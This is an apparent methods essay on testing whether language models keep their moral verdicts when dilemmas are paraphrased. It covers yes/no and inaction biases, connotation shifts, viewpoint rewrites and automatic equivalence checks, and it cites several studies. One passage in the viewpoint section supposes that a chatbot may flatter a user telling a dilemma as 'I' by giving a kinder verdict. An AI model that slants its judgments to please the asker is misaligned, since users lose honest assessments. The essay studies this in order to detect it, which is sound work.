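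*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, all since superseded, with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas and nine set self-interest against the common good, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than the human participants did.

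The models favored inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. This suggests a general bias against recommending action, rather than a defensible principle such as that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the bias. The version trained to be a chatbot had it, but the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. They conclude that chatbot training probably causes the bias, though this evidence comes from a single family of models.

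The researcher can check who dies in each paraphrase if Mara does nothing, and remove any paraphrase that turns her act into an omission. Otherwise, a preference for inaction could inflate the flip rate.

### Reversing the question

A paraphrase can keep the story the same but reverse the question, so that "yes" means what "no" meant before. Cheung and colleagues tested this on language models and 474 people in their second experiment. Most of the models tended to answer "no" whatever it meant, so their advice reversed when the question did. The people did not show this bias. A third experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, gave the same result.

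*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar tendency in models of the same period. When its English questions offered "yes" and "no" instead of the neutral labels A and B, the number of answers on the "no" side rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

This bias is easy to miss in a paraphrase test. Suppose the researcher asks "Do you approve of Mara turning the valve?" and then "Do you oppose Mara turning the valve?" If the model answers "no" both times, its verdicts conflict, whereas "no" followed by "yes" gives the same verdict twice. The researcher therefore has to translate every answer into a verdict on Mara before counting flips.

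Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a way to separate the model's moral view from its attraction to a word. Let p₊ be the probability that the model sides with turning the valve when "yes" expresses that view, and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" expresses it. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋,

where z estimates the model's view and b its pull towards "yes" (if positive) or "no" (if negative). Suppose a model says that it approves in 30% of runs and that it opposes in 20%. Then p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.8, because in 80% of runs it answers that it does not oppose her. This gives z = 0.1 and b = −0.5. The model is almost neutral about Mara but leans heavily towards "no". A researcher who had asked only whether it approved would have concluded that it was against her.

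Huang applied this method to 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models in 23 configurations, without changing the text of any story. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored b = −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". A model that always answered "no" would score −1. Huang also reversed the order of the options and attributed −0.70 of the −0.91 to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position.

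When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning effort showed a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. With the original "yes" and "no" labels, it had seemed nearly unbiased (−0.08). Newer models therefore don't all lean towards "no", but every configuration showed some bias of this kind.

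Asking for a decision in free text avoids having to choose labels. Huang also tried this, using other models to classify the replies. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored.

A reversed question must also be the exact opposite of the original. "Was it permissible to turn the valve?" and "Was it permissible to leave the valve alone?" are not opposites, because both options may be permissible and a model can consistently answer "yes" to both. Even "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites, since someone may do neither. For Mara's case, the safest reversal is "Was this impermissible?", with every other word unchanged.

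### Checks for each edit

| Edit to Mara's case | Feature changed | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| "will die" becomes "may die" | Probability | Ask how many of 100 such accidents would kill each person |
| "four workers" becomes "several workers" | Number harmed | Match an exact number to each group |
| "die" becomes "are casualties" | Severity | Look for a plain word for death |
| A summary omits the one worker or the four | Number harmed | Fill in the grid from the paraphrase alone |
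| "can turn" becomes "has to turn" | Alternatives | Check that Mara can still do nothing |
| "one will die" becomes "four will be saved" | Which outcomes are explicit (disputed) | Make all four outcomes explicit, and report flips separately |
| "Mara turns the valve" becomes "The valve turns" | Who acts | Find the agent of each verb that leads to a death |
| "kills" becomes "lets die" | Act or omission | Ask who dies if Mara does nothing, and whether the verb fits |
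| "permissible" becomes "impermissible" | What "yes" means | Translate each answer into a verdict before counting flips |

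## How paraphrases change tone, viewpoint and implied intent

A paraphrase of Mara's case can keep the deaths, their certainty and her act the same, and still lead readers to a different verdict. Here are three invented replacements for the sentence "She turns the valve":

- "She turns the valve, and one worker dies so that four can live."
- "She turns the valve and condemns a helpless worker."
- "She has to turn the valve."

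None of them changes who lives and who dies, but each one suggests something about Mara that the base vignette does not.

### Meaning that a text only implies

The words "so that" usually introduce a purpose. "One worker dies so that four can live" therefore suggests that the death is the means of saving the four, but in the base vignette it is only a side effect. Some readers will take the phrase more loosely, to mean that the rescue also results in a death, and the researcher can't know which reading a model's answer reflects. It is safer to attach the purpose to Mara's act, as in "She turns the valve so that the four can live", because that sentence would still be true if the other room were empty.

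"Condemns" adds blame because it sounds disapproving and suggests that Mara has passed sentence on the worker. "Helpless" adds almost no information, since a worker who will certainly die can't escape. But the other four workers are just as helpless, so using the word for only one of the five directs the reader's sympathy to that person.

"Has to turn the valve" adds an excuse. Readers may conclude that Mara had no alternative (see the previous section), or that she could have left the valve alone but had a duty to turn it. On the second reading, the paraphrase already contains the answer to its own question.

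Small wording changes can also affect tone and implied intent. "Only one worker will die" plays down the death. "She turns the valve anyway" implies that she thought about the worker and went ahead, although the base vignette doesn't specify what she knew. "She ends up killing one worker" makes the death sound accidental.

Readers draw such conclusions because they expect writers to choose their words for a reason and to mention only what matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that moral vignettes depend on this expectation, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a maxim of relevance. If a paraphrase mentions that Mara quarrelled with the one worker that morning, readers will suspect a motive, even though the text never states that the quarrel influenced her.

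The researcher can add a denial to test whether a text states something or only implies it. "Mara had quarrelled with the worker, but this played no part in her decision" makes sense, so the motive was only implied. "One worker will die, but he will survive" is a contradiction, so the death was stated. Both kinds of meaning can change a verdict, so when the researcher compares a paraphrase with the feature list, she should also write down what an ordinary reader would conclude about Mara's motives, knowledge and character.

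### What a verb implies about the people in a story

*Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) introduces a systematic way to record what verbs imply. Each frame lists what a verb suggests about the agent (who acts) and the theme (the person or thing acted on). In the paper's main example, "x violated y", the writer seems to be against x and sympathetic to y. The sentence also suggests that y dislikes x, that something bad happened to y, that y is distressed, and that y had some value, since it makes little sense to violate something worthless.

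Each frame has nine entries, each of which is positive, negative or neutral. Three record attitudes: the writer's towards the agent, the writer's towards the theme, and the agent's and theme's towards each other. The other six record the effect on the agent and on the theme, the value of each, and the state of mind of each. Rashkin and colleagues collected frames for 1,000 verbs common in the *New York Times*. They put each verb into five simple sentences, had three people answer questions about each sentence, and averaged the 15 answers to each question.

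*Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) added two more entries, power and agency. Power records who seems to have authority over whom. Someone who "implores" a tribunal to show mercy seems to have less power than the tribunal, while someone who "demands" mercy seems to have more. Agency records whether the person who acts seems decisive. A princess who "waits" for her prince has little agency. Because agency in this sense is an impression, a paraphrase can lower Mara's agency even if she still turns the valve herself.

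Here is how a few wordings of Mara's act might look in these terms. The entries are illustrative judgments and do not come from either lexicon:

| Wording | Attitude to Mara | Attitude to the one worker | Mara's power over the worker | Mara's agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "turns the valve" | Neutral | Not expressed | Not expressed | Moderate |
| "condemns the worker" | Negative | Sympathetic | High | High |
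| "sacrifices the worker" | Unclear | Values the worker | High | High |
| "resorts to turning the valve" | Sympathetic | Not expressed | Not expressed | Low |
| "fails the worker" | Negative | Sympathetic | Some responsibility | Low |

The researcher can compare the entries for the original verb with those for its replacement and reread any paraphrase where they differ. This catches wordings that a ban on judgmental adjectives would miss. The sample prompt for Mara's case told the paraphrasing model not to call anyone good, bad, brave or careless, but the model could follow that instruction and still write "condemns the worker".

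A text can be slanted in this way without being false. In news reports that could all have been accurate, Rashkin and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets frequently presented Barack Obama as someone who "attacks" or "criticizes" others, while left-leaning outlets presented him as the target.

Connotation frames are too coarse to decide whether a paraphrase is valid. The annotators' agreement was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 for the original nine entries, 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. However, annotators rarely gave opposite answers and mostly disagreed about whether a verb was neutral or slightly positive or negative. The frames can therefore distinguish "condemns" from "rescues" more reliably than "turns" from "resorts to turning". They also describe verbs in general, but what a verb implies depends on the sentence. "Kill" normally reflects badly on the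 agent, but it doesn't when Mara kills the power to a faulty machine. The frames also cover only verbs, so they miss the effect of "helpless", "only" and "so that".

### When a rewriter makes a harsh story bland

A paraphrasing model can also remove emotion that was in the original. Here is an invented example:

> Hazardous fumes are approaching an area occupied by four workers, with fatal consequences. Mara can operate a valve that redirects the fumes to an adjacent area, resulting in one fatality. She proceeds accordingly. Was this permissible?

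This reads like an incident report, but the paraphrase has also lost facts. "Fatal consequences" omits that all four workers will die, and "one fatality" omits that the victim is a worker. "She proceeds accordingly" leaves readers to infer what Mara did. The researcher has to check for such losses before she can attribute a flip to tone. If only the tone had changed, a flip would count against the model, because under most moral theories tone shouldn't change the verdict.

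Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found similar losses in real texts. They asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, in response to an expert's comments. One student had mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". GPT-5 mini changed this to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The word "fatal" still indicates a death, but the revision omits the woman and the claim that the car killed her.

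That was a general revision, which gives a model more freedom than a paraphrase does. However, Claude Haiku made a worse change when it was supposed to correct only the grammar. A student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for these cars. The corrected version reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and made the conclusion more certain by dropping "perhaps".

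Language models do not always make texts blander. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the revised essays contained more emotional language than the originals, both positive and negative. *CLEAR* (2025) measured how the tone of argumentative texts changed when Llama 3.1 improved them. Just under half became more negative and just over a quarter became more positive, while the average moved only slightly towards neutral. The size of these shifts is hard to interpret because *CLEAR* expressed each one as a percentage of the original text's tone score. If that score is close to zero, replacing a single word can produce a very large percentage. Even so, the average can barely change while individual texts shift in both directions, so researchers have to compare tone text by text.

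The most relevant measurements come from personal stories, because these resemble the dilemmas people bring to chatbots. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 of them, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. Each model rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked for an improved version that kept the meaning, another simply for a rewrite, and the third for an improved version that kept the author's voice and emotional tone.

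All three models changed the stories in the same direction, whether the prompt said "improve" or "rewrite". They used longer words, more abstract language, and fewer contractions, first-person pronouns and words such as "because". The narrators seemed to look back on events from a distance instead of living through them. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller on average but did not reverse them. It was better at preventing additions, such as dramatic emphasis, than the loss of informal and personal features.

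The loss of causal words is the most worrying of these changes for moral vignettes. If a narrator writes "I left because he threatened me" and the model turns this into "He threatened me, and I left", most readers will still infer the motive, but the text no longer states it. In a story with several events, they may infer the wrong one. This measurement is less certain than the others because the number of connectives varied more when van Nuenen had the same stories rewritten again. Van Nuenen concluded from high similarity scores between originals and rewrites that the changes mainly affected style, but one missing "because" may barely change the score for a whole story.

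The effect of a neutral rewrite also depends on whether a person or a model wrote the original. *DSIPA* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, reports that rewriting in an unemotional tone changes the sentiment of human texts considerably more than that of machine-written ones. If a researcher applies the same instruction to Reddit posts and to vignettes from GPT-4, the posts will probably change more. A higher flip rate for the posts would then be weak evidence that models are less consistent on real dilemmas.

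### Removing loaded language on purpose

Some researchers want a rewriter to take out judgmental wording. Kilov and colleagues argue that published vignettes already show the model some of what is morally relevant. The vignettes include only the details that matter, use verbs such as "steal", "lie" or "save", and end with an explicit choice. A model that names the relevant features of such a story may only be repeating what the wording highlights.

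To test this, Kilov and colleagues compared six models with ordinary people on two sets of 12 vignettes. One set came from published research. For the other, GPT-4o rewrote 30 unpublished stories to remove morally loaded language, among other changes, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. Several hundred non-experts then compared the answers in pairs. On the published vignettes, four of the models were better than ordinary people at identifying the morally relevant features. On the new ones, no model was better and three were worse.

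The result fits their argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of loaded language. The new stories also contained irrelevant details, such as the colour of the walls, and could not have been in the models' training data. Either difference might explain the drop. To measure the effect of loaded language, a researcher would have to give the models versions of each story that differ only in the loaded words.

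The neutral rewriting was also incomplete. In one story, a family is described as "ill-educated" and "addicted to expensive habits", which would prejudice many readers against them. In others, a character's sexual orientation is included for no apparent reason, and a reader who follows Grice's maxim may wonder why it matters.

A more difficult problem is that loaded words often convey facts as well as attitudes. In one of the new stories, a girl puts a pack of gum in her pocket, and her brother later sees that she has the gum, "which was not paid for". Saying that she "stole" it would express disapproval, but it would also mean that she took the gum knowingly. As the story is written, she might have meant to give it to her mother at the checkout and forgotten. This ambiguity suits Kilov and colleagues, who want to test whether a model identifies what is at stake. In a paraphrase test, it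 would be drift if the original made her intention clear, because intention is morally relevant.

A neutral paraphrase therefore has to state the fact separately when it removes the word. These examples are invented:

| Loaded wording | Neutral, but loses a fact | Neutral, and keeps the fact |
|---|---|---|
| "She stole the gum." | "She has gum that nobody paid for." | "She took the gum and knew that nobody had paid for it." |
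| "He lied to his sister." | "He told his sister something false." | "He told his sister something he knew was false, to make her believe it." |
| "She abandoned her friend." | "She left her friend." | "She left her friend, although she knew he needed her help." |

The versions in the last column are longer and a little stiff. Some disapproval remains because the facts reflect badly on the person, and the researcher can't remove that disapproval without changing the case.

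### Retelling a story from another viewpoint

A change of viewpoint can look harmless because it may affect only the pronouns. Here is Mara's case in the first person:

> Toxic fumes are drifting towards a room with four workers and will kill them. I can turn a valve that sends the fumes into another room, where one worker will die. I turn the valve. Was this permissible?

The base vignette doesn't say whether Mara knows about the one worker. In this version she must know, because she is the narrator. The change of viewpoint has therefore added information that the feature list leaves out. A researcher who wants to vary the viewpoint should state in the base vignette what Mara knows, so that every version contains the same information.

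The reader may also trust the story less. Readers normally accept what an anonymous narrator tells them about an invented case, but Mara has an interest in making her decision look good. If she says that the fumes "will kill" the four, a cautious reader may wonder whether she is exaggerating. Retelling a real complaint in the third person has the opposite effect. "My brother never helps" is one person's accusation, but "The main person's brother never helps" sounds like an established fact.

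A chatbot may also take "I" to mean the user and flatter them with a kinder verdict. Who is asking doesn't affect whether Mara's act was permissible, so a change in verdict for this reason is the kind of inconsistency that a paraphrase test should detect. But it is hard to separate from the effects of the added knowledge and the lower trust.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied viewpoint on a large scale, using dilemmas posted to Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum between January and March 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 variants of each post: three surface edits, two viewpoint rewrites, and six that added or changed remarks to make the narrator look better or worse. Four other models then judged the variants. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. The models made 129,156 judgments, not counting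 those on the original posts.

| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after viewpoint rewrites | Rerun disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The columns measure different things, which is why DeepSeek's verdicts seem to vary more often on identical texts than on edited ones. The last column gives the share of posts on which three identical runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip means that a single verdict on a variant differs from the majority of those runs. A fourth identical run would differ from that majority in roughly one third to two thirds of the posts that split the first three. A comparable chance rate is therefore about 4% to 9% for DeepSeek and about 1% to 3% for GPT-4.1. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva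 treat surface edits as mostly noise, but these estimates suggest that the edits had a small effect of their own, at least on GPT-4.1. Viewpoint rewrites flip verdicts far more often than chance on either calculation.

In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped after a viewpoint rewrite, so the viewpoint flips were not limited to posts where any edit would have changed the verdict. The viewpoint rewrites also made the models less likely to blame only one side and more likely to blame everyone or no one.

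The variants with added remarks had a flip rate of 10.8%. In one post, a man says he questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong. One variant replaces his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." This was meant to help him, but three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The events are the same in both versions, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call factually identical, but the man's attitude is different. Someone who wonders whether he overstepped seems more likely to respect his girlfriend's choice next time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sensibly don't count these variants among those that should leave the verdict unchanged, since the added remarks could be evidence.

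### Details missing from the printed examples

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva print one example of each kind of variant. In the original version of their third-person example, the narrator says that an ex gave them "his old gaming chair" because they needed one, and that the two broke up. In the rewrite, a "partner" gives "the main person" an old gaming chair and tells them to keep it. The rewrite omits the break-up and the narrator's need for a chair. If the dispute is about who owns the chair now, the break-up could be the most important fact in the story.

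Both printed texts run several clauses together without punctuation, which suggests they were shortened, so the complete rewrite may mention the break-up elsewhere. But shortening can't explain why the "ex" became a "partner". That change probably came from the instruction in Gemini's prompt to refer to people by their roles, which gave "their partner" as an example.

The original is also ambiguous. The narrator writes "I needed one after we broke up he said keep the chair", where "after we broke up" could describe when the narrator needed one or when the ex made his offer. A rewriter that adds punctuation has to choose one meaning. Informal posts contain many such sentences, so even a careful rewrite can remove an ambiguity.

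Other examples raise similar doubts. To make a narrator sound confident, one variant removes the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up". This cuts the remorse, as intended, but perhaps also the only admission that the narrator blew up. Another variant replaces a question about being a "bratty, selfish little sister" with "I feel like I messed up here", which may hide how the people are related.

These examples can't show how common such losses are, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose cases in which at least three of the four models had flipped, and faulty rewrites are more likely to cause flips. Two people checked 100 variants and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict, but a variant can preserve the conflict and still lose a relevant detail.

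### Whether the viewpoint caused the flips

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrative perspective as morally significant, but their third-person rewrites do not test perspective alone. The prompt also asked Gemini to describe events neutrally and in clear language, so a rewrite could replace "I" with "the main person" and also remove the narrator's anger. The 27.3% flip rate for these rewrites could come from the change in viewpoint or the change in tone.

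The "first-person" rewrites are even harder to interpret, because the original posts are already in the first person. Gemini had to remove references to Reddit and end with a question such as "Am I at fault?" In the printed example, the only change is from "AITA", the forum's abbreviation for "Am I the asshole", to "Am I at fault". Yet their flip rate was 21.3%, not far below the third-person rate. Something other than grammatical person must have caused most of the first-person flips.

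Verdicts may differ because one version asks whether someone is at fault and the other asks whether they are an asshole. If a man forgets to close a gate and his neighbour's dog escapes, he is at fault, but few people would call him an asshole. Someone who rudely insists on a refund that a shop owes her may be an asshole without being at fault for the dispute. A model that answers the two questions differently may therefore be consistent.

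The instructions to the judging models probably changed too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva state that each version received a prompt suited to its format, and their appendix has separate prompts for the original, first-person and third-person texts. The prompt for the original posts names the forum and uses its labels, such as "Not the Asshole". The first-person prompt calls the text an ethical dilemma and uses labels such as "Not_At_Fault". The third-person prompt combines a question about whether the main person is "the asshole" with labels about fault. But they also say that the four models evaluated each condition with "identical user-message instructions".

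The two statements are compatible if "identical" means that all four models received the same prompt for a given version. That seems the most likely reading, because the first-person variant in the table of examples has the same name as one of the prompts in the appendix. If so, a viewpoint flip can change the story, the question and the labels at once. The forum's name may also matter, because most posters there are judged not to be at fault, and a model that recognises the forum may lean towards that verdict.

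Instructions can affect verdicts even when the posts stay the same. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task, 22.5% of the verdicts changed, almost as many as after the viewpoint rewrites. The comparison is imperfect because this test used only 100 original posts, with equal numbers from four verdict categories. It therefore contained a larger share of posts on which the models blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts flipped most easily. The models also reacted differently to the two changes. GPT-4.1 was the least sensitive to viewpoint rewrites but the most sensitive to the moved instructions, which changed 39% of its verdicts. Moving instructions is not the same as rewording them, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many of the viewpoint flips came from the prompts.

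Even without this problem, some of the flips could reflect accurate reading, because a viewpoint rewrite can change morally relevant features, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede. Their results give little support to another possible explanation, that models trust a third-person narrator more. If that were the main cause, verdicts should have favored narrators more after the rewrites, because the narrators' accusations would sound like facts. Among the viewpoint flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, about 60% shifted toward blaming the narrator. This is not strong evidence of a bias against narrators, because the models had initially excused most of them, so more verdicts could change in that direction.

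A cleaner experiment would use one question and one set of labels throughout. The researcher would replace "AITA" with "Am I at fault" in the original post, leave the rest unchanged, and record the verdict. She would then compare it with the verdict on a third-person version that keeps every fact and the original tone but uses the question "Is the main person at fault?" Flips between the original post and the reworded post would show the effect of the question and labels. Flips between the reworded post and the third-person version would show the effect of viewpoint, together with whatever the change of narrator implies about knowledge and trust. She could add a neutral first-person version to measure the effect of tone.

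## Automatic checks of equivalence

A third-person retelling is useful only if it keeps every fact of the original, so someone has to check it. One person can compare a few dozen pairs of texts in a day, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study used more than 32,000 variants. Researchers working at that scale use software to compare the texts.

Researchers commonly check equivalence with similarity scores, entailment tests or language models that act as judges. Each method compares the base vignette with a paraphrase and accepts the paraphrase if a number or rating reaches a threshold. The methods compute different things, so they miss different kinds of changes in meaning.

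### Similarity scores

The simplest check converts each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from the text. Training gives texts with related content similar lists. The check then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. A researcher might, for example, accept every paraphrase that scores above 0.85.

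Sauter and Schirmer used this check in their study of how context affects moral judgments. They had edited some scenarios to make the relationships in them neutral, so that a later version could turn a stranger into a relative. The edited scenarios had an average similarity of 0.90 to their originals. When they paired edited scenarios with randomly chosen originals 10,000 times, the average was 0.27. They concluded that the edits had preserved the meaning, apart from the intended changes to relationships.

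Beating random pairs is a weak test. A random pair might combine a story about hostages with one about cheating in an exam, and almost any two texts about the same hostages will be more similar than that. The gap between 0.90 and 0.27 therefore shows that the edited scenarios were still about the same situations, but not that they kept every morally relevant feature, such as relationships. This did no harm in Sauter and Schirmer's study because the edited scenarios served as new base texts, but in a paraphrase test the same edits would count as drift.

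BERTScore compares the texts in smaller pieces. It computes an embedding for each word in its context, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. For a base vignette x and a paraphrase p, one half of the score is

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, pⱼ),

where |x| is the number of words in x. The other half, P, starts from the words of the paraphrase instead, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R).

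Mara's case has 38 words. Suppose a paraphrase changes only "will kill them" to "could kill them", the best match for "will" has a similarity of 0.7, and the other 37 words match perfectly. R is then (37 + 0.7)/38, or about 0.99. The real score would differ a little, because changing one word also affects the embeddings of its neighbours, but it would still be very high. It would also stay high if the one worker and the four swapped places, because nearly every word would still have an exact counterpart.

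ParaScore addresses a different weakness. An exact copy of the base vignette gets a perfect similarity score but is useless as a paraphrase, so ParaScore adds a reward for different wording. Without a human-written paraphrase for comparison, it has the form

score = sim(x, p) + ω · d(x, p),

where sim is a similarity like BERTScore, d measures how much the wording differs, up to a limit, and ω is a small weight. The reward can make up for lost similarity. If a paraphrase has a similarity of 0.77 and earns a reward of 0.04, it passes the threshold of 0.8 that Bonagiri and colleagues used for their Moral Consistency Corpus. ParaScore is thus better at excluding copies, but no better at detecting a changed fact.

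All these scores become less sensitive as the texts get longer. Under the same assumptions, changing "will" to "could" in a 400-word Reddit post would lower R by less than 0.001. Many embedding models also discard everything after the first few hundred words, so a change in the last paragraph may not affect the score at all.

A very low score is still useful because it usually means the paraphrase is garbled or about something else. A high score mainly shows that the two texts share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

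### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Four workers will die" entails "Some workers will die", but not the reverse. Two texts pass a test of two-way entailment if each entails the other. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) defines paraphrases this way, using the term "mutual implication".

Software for this test takes two texts in order and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. Writing E(x → p) for that probability, the researcher accepts a paraphrase if

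min(E(x → p), E(p → x)) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold such as 0.9. Taking the lower of the two probabilities means that a paraphrase has to pass in both directions. "Was this permissible?" is neither true nor false, so the question has no place in this test, and the researcher has to compare it separately.

Here is how the test works on Mara's case if a careful person applies it by hand:

| Change | Base entails paraphrase? | Paraphrase entails base? | Result |
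|---|---|---|---|
| "will kill them" becomes "could kill them" | Yes | No | Rejected |
| The one worker is left out | Yes | No | Rejected |
| "one worker" becomes "one worker, her brother," | No | Yes | Rejected |
| "drifting" becomes "moving" | Yes | Strictly, no | Rejected, though harmless |
| "She turns the valve" becomes "She turns the valve anyway" | Yes | Yes | Accepted, though it hints at what she knew |

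The first three rows show why entailment must be tested in both directions. A paraphrase that weakens or omits a fact no longer entails the base vignette, while the base vignette doesn't entail a paraphrase that adds a fact. Similarity scores could easily miss all three changes.

The fourth row shows that even the harmless paraphrase from the first section would fail a strict standard, because fumes can move without drifting, for example if a fan blows them along. In practice, researchers use a looser notion of entailment. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, say that one text entails another if someone who reads and trusts the first would most likely infer that the second is true. By that standard, "moving" may well be close enough to "drifting".

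But the looser standard also accepts additions that readers would have guessed. For example, a paraphrase that adds that Mara knows about the one worker could pass in both directions, although the base vignette doesn't say whether she does.

It can also blur facts. *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019) presents "Yoga is used to calm down body and mind" and "Yoga helps you relax, physically and mentally" as identical in meaning. That is reasonable for judging a translation, but people can use something for a purpose without it helping. In a vignette about a doctor who gives a patient a risky drug, it matters whether the drug "is used to" treat the disease or "helps" treat it.

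Implied meaning causes the opposite problem, because even a perfectly strict test would miss it. Adding "anyway", as in the last row, doesn't change the circumstances in which the sentence is true. Swapping the clauses of "Mara turned the valve and the worker died" doesn't either, if "and" only joins two facts. A loose test, which includes what readers would infer, might detect the changed order of events, but it will also accept the guess about Mara's knowledge.

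Long texts are difficult for entailment models because much of their training data consists of pairs of single sentences. A researcher can split a vignette and compare it sentence by sentence, but "She turns the valve" doesn't identify "she" on its own. It is better to check each sentence of one text against the whole of the other, though more checks mean more chances of error. Mara's case has three sentences besides the question, so it needs six checks, three in each direction. If each check correctly accepts a sound sentence 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, a valid paraphrase passes all six about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). A post of 30 sentences needs 60 checks, and a valid paraphrase of it passes only about 30% of the time. Lowering the threshold would let more valid paraphrases pass, but also more paraphrases that change the meaning.

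Entailment models can also react to wording that should make no difference. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024), a language model reworded the sentence to be inferred while keeping its meaning. Entailment models often changed their answers, both on the kind of data they were trained on and on other data. This is the fault that a paraphrase test is meant to find. As in a paraphrase test, a changed answer is a mistake only if the rewording preserved the meaning.

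Reliance on shared words is a related weakness. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* introduced a benchmark to test whether paraphrase detection software compares meanings or mostly words. A leading model of the time, trained on collections of paraphrases, did poorly on it. Training on additional examples like those in the benchmark improved the results, so the weakness came at least partly from the training data.

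Both experiments used models that are now old. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the 2024 experiment, recommends testing any model's grasp of meaning with rewordings that preserve it. A researcher can test her own check this way by writing five versions of "one worker will die" that keep its meaning. If the check accepts some and rejects others, its result for a new paraphrase partly depends on luck.

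### Language models as judges

A researcher can give a general-purpose language model both texts and ask, for example, "Do these texts have the same meaning? Answer yes or no." She can also ask for a rating from 1 to 5 and choose the lowest rating she will accept. The model can process a whole vignette, and she can tell it in plain English what counts as a difference.

In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested such judges on short requests to find something in a picture, such as "the youngest person". They wanted rewordings that kept the meaning but made an image model fail, so they needed a reliable way to exclude rewordings that changed the meaning. They found three faults in the judges.

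Common definitions of a paraphrase, such as different expressions of the same meaning, were too broad to give reliable results. The judges also often ignored changes in capital letters and final punctuation. Zinkovich and colleagues counted these changes as errors, but such changes would rarely matter in a moral vignette.

The judges also accepted long, abstract paraphrases that read like riddles. One of these replaced "the youngest person" with whoever would be nearest the beginning if everybody in the picture lined up in order of birth. Zinkovich and colleagues object that this is wordy and indirect. A worse fault is that it seems to reverse the meaning, because a line in order of birth starts with the oldest person.

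To measure the errors, Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 pairs by hand and compared the labels with the judges' answers. They tried a simple yes-or-no prompt and two detailed prompts with ten worked examples and a five-point scale, on which only a 5 counted as acceptance. They also tried adding two filters. One removed paraphrases with changed capitals or punctuation, and the other removed those with a cosine similarity below 0.825. The table shows some of the results. The last column follows from the others if 111 of the 310 pairs were valid, a number that fits all the published rates:

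| Judge | Valid pairs it accepted | Share of accepted pairs that were valid | Faulty pairs it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, simple prompt | 96% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B, detailed prompt | 95% | 53% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B, detailed prompt and filters | 85% | 67% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, simple prompt and filters | 60% | 80% | 9% |

With the simple prompt, Qwen3-32B accepted almost every valid paraphrase, but also more than half of the faulty ones. Zinkovich and colleagues took that prompt from work on *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a benchmark for paraphrase detection, where it had performed best. The detailed prompt helped a little and the filters helped more, though the published figures don't separate the effects of the similarity and punctuation filters. Many of the pairs came from software designed to produce misleading requests, so a judge might do better on ordinary paraphrases.

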